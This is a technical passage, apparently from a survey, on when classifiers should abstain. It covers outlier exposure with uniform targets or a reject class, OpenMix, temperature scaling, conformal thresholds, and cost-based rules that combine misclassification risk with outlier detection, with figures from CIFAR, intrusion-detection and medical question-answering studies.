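Uniform targets lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, much more than the spread between runs. On CIFAR-10, two of the three differences were within that spread. The harm is clearer at a threshold that accepts 95% of the WideResNet's correct CIFAR-10 answers. Such a threshold also accepted 30.2% of its wrong answers after ordinary training and 38.8% after outlier exposure.

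Zhu and colleagues blame the way uniform targets compress features, pulling the images of each class closer together relative to the distance between classes. This helps separate a class from unrelated outliers, but a misclassified truck is already inside the wrong class's region, and tightening that region moves the truck closer to the images that belong there. They compare this to label smoothing, which trains a network on slightly softened labels and can erase information about which images are hard to classify.

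They also note that confidence in correct answers falls. That can't be the whole explanation, because lowering every confidence in the same proportion leaves AUROC unchanged. The ideal solution suggests one way the order could change. In a ten-class network, uniform targets give an input with a true top probability of 0.9 a confidence of only 0.58 at a point where $p(i|x)=0.6$. An input with a top probability of 0.7 and no outliers nearby keeps its 0.7, so the answer more likely to be right ranks lower. An ideal energy-margin network or renormalised reject class would rank the two correctly. The cleaned outlier set excludes the CIFAR classes, so this kind of overlap probably explains only part of the harm.

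An energy-trained network still needs its softmax probabilities to rank its answers by how likely they are to be wrong. With ordinary ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-100, scoring answers by energy instead of the top probability lowered the AUROC for detecting mistakes from 84.9% to 76.8%. That experiment changed only the score, so it doesn't show how energy-margin training affects the ranking.

### OpenMix and its price

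OpenMix blends a labelled image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, and splits the target between the image's class and a reject class. A blend of 60% truck and 40% outlier has a target of 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "reject". Zhu and colleagues draw the proportions at random, mostly between 30% and 70%, and train on the blends alongside the ordinary images. The idea is that misclassified images resemble task images much more than outliers do, so training should include examples between task images and outliers.

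The reject class matters as much as the blending. "Blends toward uniform" divides the second part of the target equally among the known classes, and it was the worst at ranking errors in all six columns. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for normally distributed data, adding blends puts more training points in sparse regions, but they don't prove that the extra points improve the ranking of errors.

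AUROC is slightly misleading here because each network makes different mistakes. With a plain reject class, the WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.8% to 78.7%, and the extra errors may have been easy to spot. Another measure in the paper averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, adding answers from most to least confident, so both poor ranking and extra mistakes raise it. For the same network, it was 4.7% with ordinary training, 5.8% with uniform targets, 5.4% with a reject class and 4.0% with OpenMix.

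RegMixup, which blends pairs of labelled images and uses no outliers, also reached 4.0%, so most of the gain on CIFAR-100 may come from blending images. The outliers seem to contribute more on CIFAR-10, where the average error was 0.48% with ordinary training, 0.34% with RegMixup and 0.23% with OpenMix.

With this remedy, the classifier loses much of the ability to detect unfamiliar images that outlier training is meant to provide. The next table shows the WideResNet's FPR95 on unfamiliar images, averaged over six outlier sets.

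| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.8% | 77.5% |
| Uniform targets | 3.5% | 49.0% |
| OpenMix | 16.9% | 68.9% |

Zhu and colleagues call OpenMix a unified method for detecting both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. It improves on ordinary training at both, but is much worse than uniform targets at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The evidence that uniform targets harm the ranking of a classifier's own errors comes from two collections of small photographs, so it's worth measuring the effect on the task at hand before giving them up.

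### What temperature scaling can repair

If outlier training makes a network underconfident on nearly all task inputs, temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 can restore its confidence. Fitting the temperature requires only held-out labelled data and no retraining, and scaling never changes the predicted class. In Santillana's intrusion experiments, which didn't involve outlier training, temperature scaling cut the calibration error for attack families from 0.098 to 0.050.

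A single temperature can't correct confidence that is too low only near the outliers. In the ten-class example, $T=0.5$ raises the uniform-target confidence from 0.918 to 0.999, close to the correct value of 1. But a task input with no outliers nearby and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two classes already has the correct confidence of 0.7, and the same temperature raises it to 0.84.

Temperature scaling can also raise confidence on outliers. For an outlier with logits (1, 0, 0), the highest softmax probability rises from 0.58 at $T=1$ to 0.79 at $T=0.5$. Fitting the temperature to labelled task data does not account for this effect, so calibration can improve on the task but get worse on the mixture of task data and outliers. Calibration on both needs checking again after scaling.

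Temperature scaling does little for the ranking of errors. It can change a ranking when there are three or more classes, so Santillana's claim that it never does is true only for a yes-or-no output. For example, logits of (10, 9, 0) and (10, 8.2, 8.2) give top probabilities of 0.73 and 0.75. At $T=2$ these become 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses the order. But the developer chooses $T$ to fit the labels, so any improvement in ranking mistakes below correct answers is a side effect.

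Temperature scaling can correct the class probabilities without changing the outlier score. With a reject class, it makes sense to drop the reject logit, fit the temperature to the $K$ class logits, and keep the original reject probability. For an energy-trained network, the developer can apply the temperature only in the softmax and compute the energy from the original logits.

A temperature fitted before deployment can also stop working when the data change. Suppose two classes were equally common in training but one is nine times as common in use. An input that fits both equally well should now have a probability of 0.9 for the common class, but the classifier will give 0.5 at any temperature.

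New classes cause even more trouble. In one of Santillana's tests, the later traffic contained port scans, a kind of attack absent from training, and the detector's AUROC on that traffic was only 0.56. Refitting the calibration on the labels of the preceding traffic lowered the mean squared error of the probabilities only from 0.539 to 0.504. Attacks made up 55.5% of the port-scan traffic, so giving every connection a probability of 0.555 would have been perfectly calibrated and lowered the error to 0.247, but it would not have distinguished attacks from normal traffic.

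## Setting the abstention threshold

After training, the developer still has to choose the score $t$ below which the system abstains, usually using only in-distribution data. Liu and colleagues, for example, choose the energy threshold so that the detector accepts a high fraction of in-distribution inputs. This fixes the share of in-distribution inputs that the system refuses, but doesn't show how many outliers it will answer.

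### A quantile of familiar scores

Suppose a developer wants to refuse 5% of in-distribution inputs. They score 1,000 such inputs that weren't used in training or in choosing the settings, sort the scores, and set $t$ at the 50th lowest. These calibration inputs don't need labels. Reusing the training images would set the threshold too high, because networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on. The system would then refuse more than 5% of new in-distribution inputs.

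Even with fresh data, the true refusal rate depends on which 1,000 inputs the developer collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses an exact formula for this variation. With $n$ calibration inputs and a target rate $\alpha$, let $\ell$ be $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. If the threshold $t$ is the $\ell$-th lowest score and the scores are continuous, the refusal rate follows a Beta$(\ell,\,n+1-\ell)$ distribution. The table gives its standard deviation in percentage points.

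| Calibration inputs | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the true refusal rate will be between 3.7% and 6.4% for about 19 calibration sets in 20. A developer who has to stay below 5% can lower $t$ to the 41st lowest score, which keeps the true rate below 5% for about nine sets in ten but lets more outliers through.

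A system can also meet a 5% refusal target while refusing every input from a class that makes up 2% of the familiar inputs. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class. Mao notes that Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed multiple thresholds in 2000 for cases where the estimated class probabilities contain errors. But each threshold needs its own calibration data. With ten calibration images per class, even setting the threshold at the lowest score gives an expected refusal rate of 1 in 11, or 9%, so ten images are too few for a 5% target.

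### What a conformal test guarantees

Conformal outlier tests express the same comparison as a p-value:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at or below } S(x)}{n+1}$$

If 24 of 1,000 calibration inputs score no higher than a new input, its p-value is 25/1,001, or about 0.025. Abstaining when the p-value is at most 0.05 gives the same threshold as above, the 50th lowest score. The test therefore detects no more outliers than the quantile does, but it comes with a proof about familiar inputs.

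If a new familiar input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any network and any score, as long as the calibration inputs did not influence the scoring function. Even a score that assigns random numbers meets this bound, though it refuses outliers at the same 5% rate as familiar inputs.

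The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so it doesn't remove the sampling error in the table. Bates and colleagues point out that a company with a single calibration set may want a guarantee for that set. They adjust the p-values upward so that, with a chosen probability, the limit holds for that set at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a probability of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The system then abstains less often and misses more outliers.

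### When most abstentions are false alarms

If 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would reject 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495. At that threshold, the CIFAR-10 network that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with uniform targets and OpenImages accepts 15.2% of outliers on average. A detector with the same rate would reject 84.8% of the 100 outliers, or about 85. Only 15% of the roughly 580 abstentions would then be outliers. The next table shows how this share changes with the frequency of outliers.

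| Share of outliers | Familiar inputs refused | Outliers refused | Outliers answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 8 | 2 |
| 1% | 495 | 85 | 15 |
| 10% | 450 | 848 | 152 |

The classifier would have got some of the refused familiar inputs wrong, so abstaining on those prevents errors. But a person who reviews the abstentions at the 1% rate will see nearly six familiar inputs for every outlier, and may start to approve them without looking.

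A developer who can process inputs in batches can directly limit the share of false alarms among flagged inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. With $\alpha=0.1$, the expected share of familiar inputs among the flagged ones is at most 10%, again averaged over calibration sets.

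This guarantee makes it hard to flag outliers when they are rare. With 1,000 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, so in a batch of 10,000 the procedure flags either nothing or at least 100 inputs. About ten familiar inputs will have the smallest possible p-value by chance. If the batch contains 100 outliers, around 90 of them must score below every calibration input before the procedure flags anything. With 10,000 calibration inputs, the minimum number of flagged inputs falls from 100 to ten.

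The abstention rate is an unreliable way to estimate how common outliers are. In the example, the system would abstain on 5% of inputs if there were no outliers and on 5.8% if 1% were outliers. That 0.8-point difference is barely larger than the 0.7-point sampling error in the 5% figure. If the true abstention rate on familiar inputs were one standard deviation lower or higher, the developer would estimate the share of outliers at about 0.1% or 1.9% instead of 1%. The estimate also requires knowing what share of outliers the detector catches, which varies with the kind of outlier. Having a person review a random sample of inputs is more reliable.

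Sometimes reviewer capacity determines the threshold. If reviewers can handle 300 of every 10,000 inputs, the developer can set $t$ at the 3% quantile of scores from recent inputs, both familiar and unfamiliar. No one has to label these inputs or know how many are outliers. However, if outliers suddenly increase, the system will answer more of them, because the number of abstentions stays the same.

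### Reading a probability from the score

A quantile threshold depends only on the order of the scores. Weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the effort of a review requires a probability, which only some of the losses provide.

A reject class does, but at the outlier frequency implied by training. Let $r$ be the reject probability, $\lambda$ the effective loss weight and $\pi$ the share of outliers in use. The corrected probability $r'$ satisfies

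$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose a network trained on outliers and familiar inputs at equal frequencies, so $\lambda=1$, assigns an input $r=0.9$, which is odds of 9 to 1 that it is an outlier. If only 1% of inputs in deployment are outliers, the odds become 9/99 and the corrected probability is about 0.08, so the input is probably familiar. The corrected probability reaches 0.5 only when $r=0.99$.

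With $\lambda=1$ and 1% outliers, subtracting $\log 99$, or about 4.6, from the reject logit corrects all the network's probabilities. The correction doesn't change the order of the reject probabilities, so it doesn't affect a quantile threshold on them, but it does affect the rule that abstains whenever the reject class has the highest probability.

For an energy-margin network, the developer can invert the ideal energy formula:

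$$p(i|x)=\frac{m_{out}-E(x)}{m_{out}-m_{in}}$$

With bounds of −23 and −5, an energy of −14 is halfway between them and means that $p(i|x)=0.5$. An energy of −20 means that $p(i|x)=0.83$. These probabilities assume that familiar inputs and outliers are equally frequent, so they need the same correction. If 1% of inputs were outliers, an energy of −14 would mean a 99% chance that the input is familiar.

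After the correction, small errors in energies near the upper bound greatly change the estimated chance of an outlier. An energy of −5.18 gives a 50% chance, while −6 gives 15%. A real network probably doesn't match its ideal energies to within 0.8, so the formula is more useful as a rough guide than as a probability. A developer with held-out outliers could instead fit a logistic curve that predicts from the energy whether an input is familiar. The logistic energy loss already learns such a curve during training.

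Both readings fail for outliers unlike those in training, because the loss doesn't constrain the network's output on them. The euro-coin classifier trained with poker chips could give a button an energy of −21, which the formula would convert to an 89% chance that the button is a coin. Correcting for frequency doesn't help, because the original probability is wrong.

With uniform targets, the top probability mixes doubt about the class with doubt about whether the input is an outlier. In the earlier ten-class example, a top probability of 0.496 could come from a familiar but ambiguous input, or from one with an obvious class and a 56% chance of being an outlier when outliers and familiar inputs are equally common. If 1% of inputs are outliers, that chance falls to 1.3%, so an answer would be right about 99% of the time on the second input but still only half the time on the first. The top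 probability alone doesn't show which correction to make, or whether to ask for a clearer photograph or discard the input.

### From costs to a threshold

Let a misclassification cost 1, an answer to an outlier cost $c$, and an abstention cost $d$. As before, $m$ is the probability of the top class if the input is familiar. The classifier answers a familiar input wrongly with probability $1-m$, so the expected cost of answering is

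$$p(i|x)(1-m)+c\,(1-p(i|x))$$

The system should answer if this is below $d$. Collecting the terms that contain $p(i|x)$ turns the condition into

$$p(i|x)\,(m+c-1)>c-d$$

Each of the scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ corresponds to a different value of $c$. With $c=1$, the left side is $p(i|x)\,m$, which is $s_2$, so the system should answer when $s_2>1-d$. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8.

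With $c=1-1/K$, adding $1/K$ to both sides gives $s_3>1-d$. One would expect this value of $c$ from training with uniform targets, because the loss treats an outlier as if its label were equally likely to be any of the $K$ classes, so a guess would be right one time in $K$. But no label an animal classifier gives a chest X-ray is right, so it's hard to think of a use where labeling an outlier should be penalized less than a mistake.

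As $c$ grows, the order approaches that of $s_1$. Dividing the left side by $c$ gives $p(i|x)$ multiplied by $1-(1-m)/c$, which is at least 0.99 when $c=100$. Choosing a score therefore also implies a judgement about costs, so having the best average FPR95 isn't enough reason for a developer to pick one.

The next table gives the expected loss from answering inputs A and B from the earlier example. A is probably familiar, but its class is ambiguous. B has a clear class, but it is slightly more likely to be an outlier than a familiar input if the two are equally common.

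| Share of outliers | A, $c=1$ | B, $c=1$ | A, $c=5$ | B, $c=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 2.72 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

At equal frequencies, A is slightly safer to answer when $c=1$ and much safer when $c=5$. At 1% outliers, B is safer unless the penalty for answering an outlier is more than 43 times the penalty for a misclassification. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, the system should refuse both inputs in the first row. In the second row, it should answer B and refuse A, whether $c$ is 1 or 5. Thresholding the uncorrected $s_1$ there would wrongly treat A as safer than B.

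The rule requires separate values for $p(i|x)$ and $m$. In the ideal case, a network with a reject class, an in-or-out output or an energy margin can provide them separately, but the maximum softmax probability of a uniform-target network can't.

### Other forms of the combined rule

The optimal rule that Narasimhan and colleagues derived earlier charges for abstaining only on familiar inputs. In the rule above, abstaining on an outlier also costs $d$, because a person still has to look at it. Dividing the expected costs by $p(i|x)$ shows how little this changes. The system should abstain when

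$$(1-m)+(c-d)\,\frac{1-p(i|x)}{p(i|x)}>d$$

Their rule has the same form. Charging for every abstention just lowers the effective cost of an outlier from $c$ to $c-d$.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid having to know the frequency of outliers. They fix the smallest acceptable share of familiar inputs that the system answers, $\rho$. They then minimise a weighted sum of the error rate on those answers and the share of outliers answered, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The best rejection score is

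$$(1-m)+\frac{\alpha\rho}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p(x|o)}{p(x|i)}$$

and the system refuses inputs with high values. For a 95% acceptance rate, the threshold is the 95th percentile of this score on familiar inputs, so the usual quantile procedure still works after the two kinds of evidence have gone into one score. In the rare case that many inputs have exactly the threshold score, the system may have to refuse some of them at random.

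Setting the weight $\alpha$ to 0.5 can treat one answered outlier as worse than 90 misclassifications, though a developer might choose it because it sounds neutral. At 95% acceptance, this setting gives the density ratio a weight of 0.95. If only 1% of inputs in use are outliers, the cost rule gives the same weight when $c$ is about 94.

Franc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can solve the combined problem in general from familiar data alone. However many labelled examples it has, it can't guarantee a near-optimal rule for every possible outlier distribution, unless it has no real choice of which inputs to refuse. Their method adds unlabelled recorded inputs, a mix of familiar ones and outliers. They report that it outperformed standard outlier detectors and SIRC, Xia and Bouganis's method for combining two scores.

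SIRC multiplies a term for class uncertainty by a term for unfamiliarity. If the top class has a probability of exactly 1, the first term is zero, and the input gets the best possible score however unfamiliar it is. The optimal rules add the two terms, so a large density ratio is enough to refuse an input.

### How well combining works

Narasimhan and colleagues tested two versions of their rule on CIFAR-100. The first trained a classifier with an in-or-out output, using unlabelled mixtures of outliers and CIFAR-100 images. The second used no outliers in training and replaced the two probabilities with existing scores.

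They penalized an answered outlier three times as heavily as a misclassification and measured the average penalty per answered input over all levels of abstention. Half the test inputs were outliers. The table averages their results over test sets, and lower is better. The training outliers came from a different source than the test outliers in the first two columns and from the same source in the third.

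| Method | 300,000 random images | OpenImages | Same source as test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum softmax probability | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.311 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.268 | 0.256 | 0.249 |
| Reject class | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| In-or-out output, earlier rule | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.231 |
| In-or-out output, combined rule | 0.255 | 0.248 | 0.213 |
| No outliers, combined rule with feature size | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.232 |

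The two in-or-out rows are the most informative comparison, because they use the same kind of training loss. Changing the rule lowered the average cost by 0.012 to 0.019. Part of this reduction may instead come from the combined version's correction for the CIFAR-100 images among the outliers.

In the last row, a rule that used only the classifier's confidence and the size of its feature vector matched or beat outlier training when the test outliers came from a different source from the training outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues think this mismatch made the trained networks estimate the density ratio poorly. When the sources matched, the trained combination did best on average.

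However, the version without outliers is sensitive to the choice of score. Replacing feature size with a residual score, which measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the usual directions, raised the cost on texture images to 0.461 in the first setting, compared with 0.350 for the ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the combination with feature size did worse than the maximum softmax probability on all eight test sets, while the residual version did better on five.

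Narasimhan and colleagues blame weak outlier scores for the ImageNet results, but the scale of the scores may matter too. One term in the formula's sum is the reciprocal of the ratio of familiar to outlier density. Feature length has no fixed scale, as we saw with $\xi$, so using it in place of that ratio can produce very different outlier terms for two networks that make the same predictions. A developer using an off-the-shelf score this way should first convert it to a density ratio with held-out outliers.

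If the costs are known before training, the network can learn the rule directly. Narasimhan and colleagues describe a reject-class loss in which every outlier counts as an example of the reject class with weight $c_{out}$, and every familiar input also counts as one with weight $1-c_{in}$. Ideally, the reject class then has the highest output exactly when

$$(1-m)+c_{out}\,\frac{p(x|o)}{p(x|i)}>c_{in}$$

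For $d=0.2$, $c=5$ and 1% outliers, the developer would set $c_{in}=0.2$ and $c_{out}=4.8/99$, or about 0.05. The developer doesn't need a threshold, but must retrain the classifier if the costs change. The reject output is also no longer the probability that an input is an outlier, because familiar inputs contribute to it. The main experiments used the in-or-out version, so they don't show how well this loss works.

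If the developer has a limit on abstentions instead of a cost for them, they can keep the trained in-or-out network and try different values of $d$. For each value they count the abstentions on held-out data, then choose the lowest-cost rule within the limit.

### Thresholds on new data

In *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a detector meant to pass questions about obstetrics and gynaecology to a language model and refuse all others. They chose its thresholds on validation questions and kept them fixed for the test. The "hard" outliers were questions rewritten for another specialty, for example with "prostate" in place of "uterus". The "easy" ones came from public collections of general and medical questions.

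Shankar and colleagues compared a two-class softmax with a learned energy, which here is a separate output rather than a sum over class logits. After training on both hard and easy outliers, energy had an FPR95 of 23.5% on hard questions, while the softmax had 33.1% according to the abstract and 35.8% according to the results table. Both were below 4% on easy questions. But when the detectors were trained only on hard outliers, FPR95 on easy ones rose to about 97–98%, so a detector that can tell gynaecology from urology may still accept a question about economics.

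Comparing each input with the five nearest familiar questions required no outliers and gave an FPR95 of only 0.6% on the easy set. It was much weaker on hard questions, with an AUROC of 0.855 compared with 0.961 for energy. A simple distance check may therefore be a useful addition to a trained detector, so that the system also refuses inputs far from anything familiar. The easy test may overstate how well both methods work, since ChatGPT wrote the familiar questions and the easy outliers came from other sources, so a detector could partly rely on style.

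These questions were held out from the same data. In live use, familiar inputs can change as well, and the conformal guarantee then no longer applies. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the required condition as exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and test inputs together would not change their joint distribution. It also notes that researchers have extended conformal p-values to covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A new camera or a new type of network traffic may change that relation too.

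If familiar scores follow a bell curve and a new camera lowers all of them by half a standard deviation, a threshold that refused 5% of familiar inputs will now refuse 12.6%. The developer would see the same abstention rate with the old camera if about 10% of the inputs were outliers and the detector caught 85% of them. The threshold needs to be lowered only in the first case, because in the second it is working as intended.

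A fixed probability threshold can also lead to too few abstentions. In Santillana's intrusion experiments, a threshold of 0.5 produced no abstentions on one dataset, even after outlier training. A quantile-based threshold would at least have produced some.

To reset a threshold, someone has to look at a random sample of recent inputs, remove the outliers and take a new quantile of the rest. The sample must include inputs that the system refused. If it contains only answered inputs, the lowest familiar scores are missing and the new threshold will be too high. With a 5% target, the first reset of this kind would raise the refusal rate to 9.75%, and a second to 14.3%, even though the inputs had not changed.
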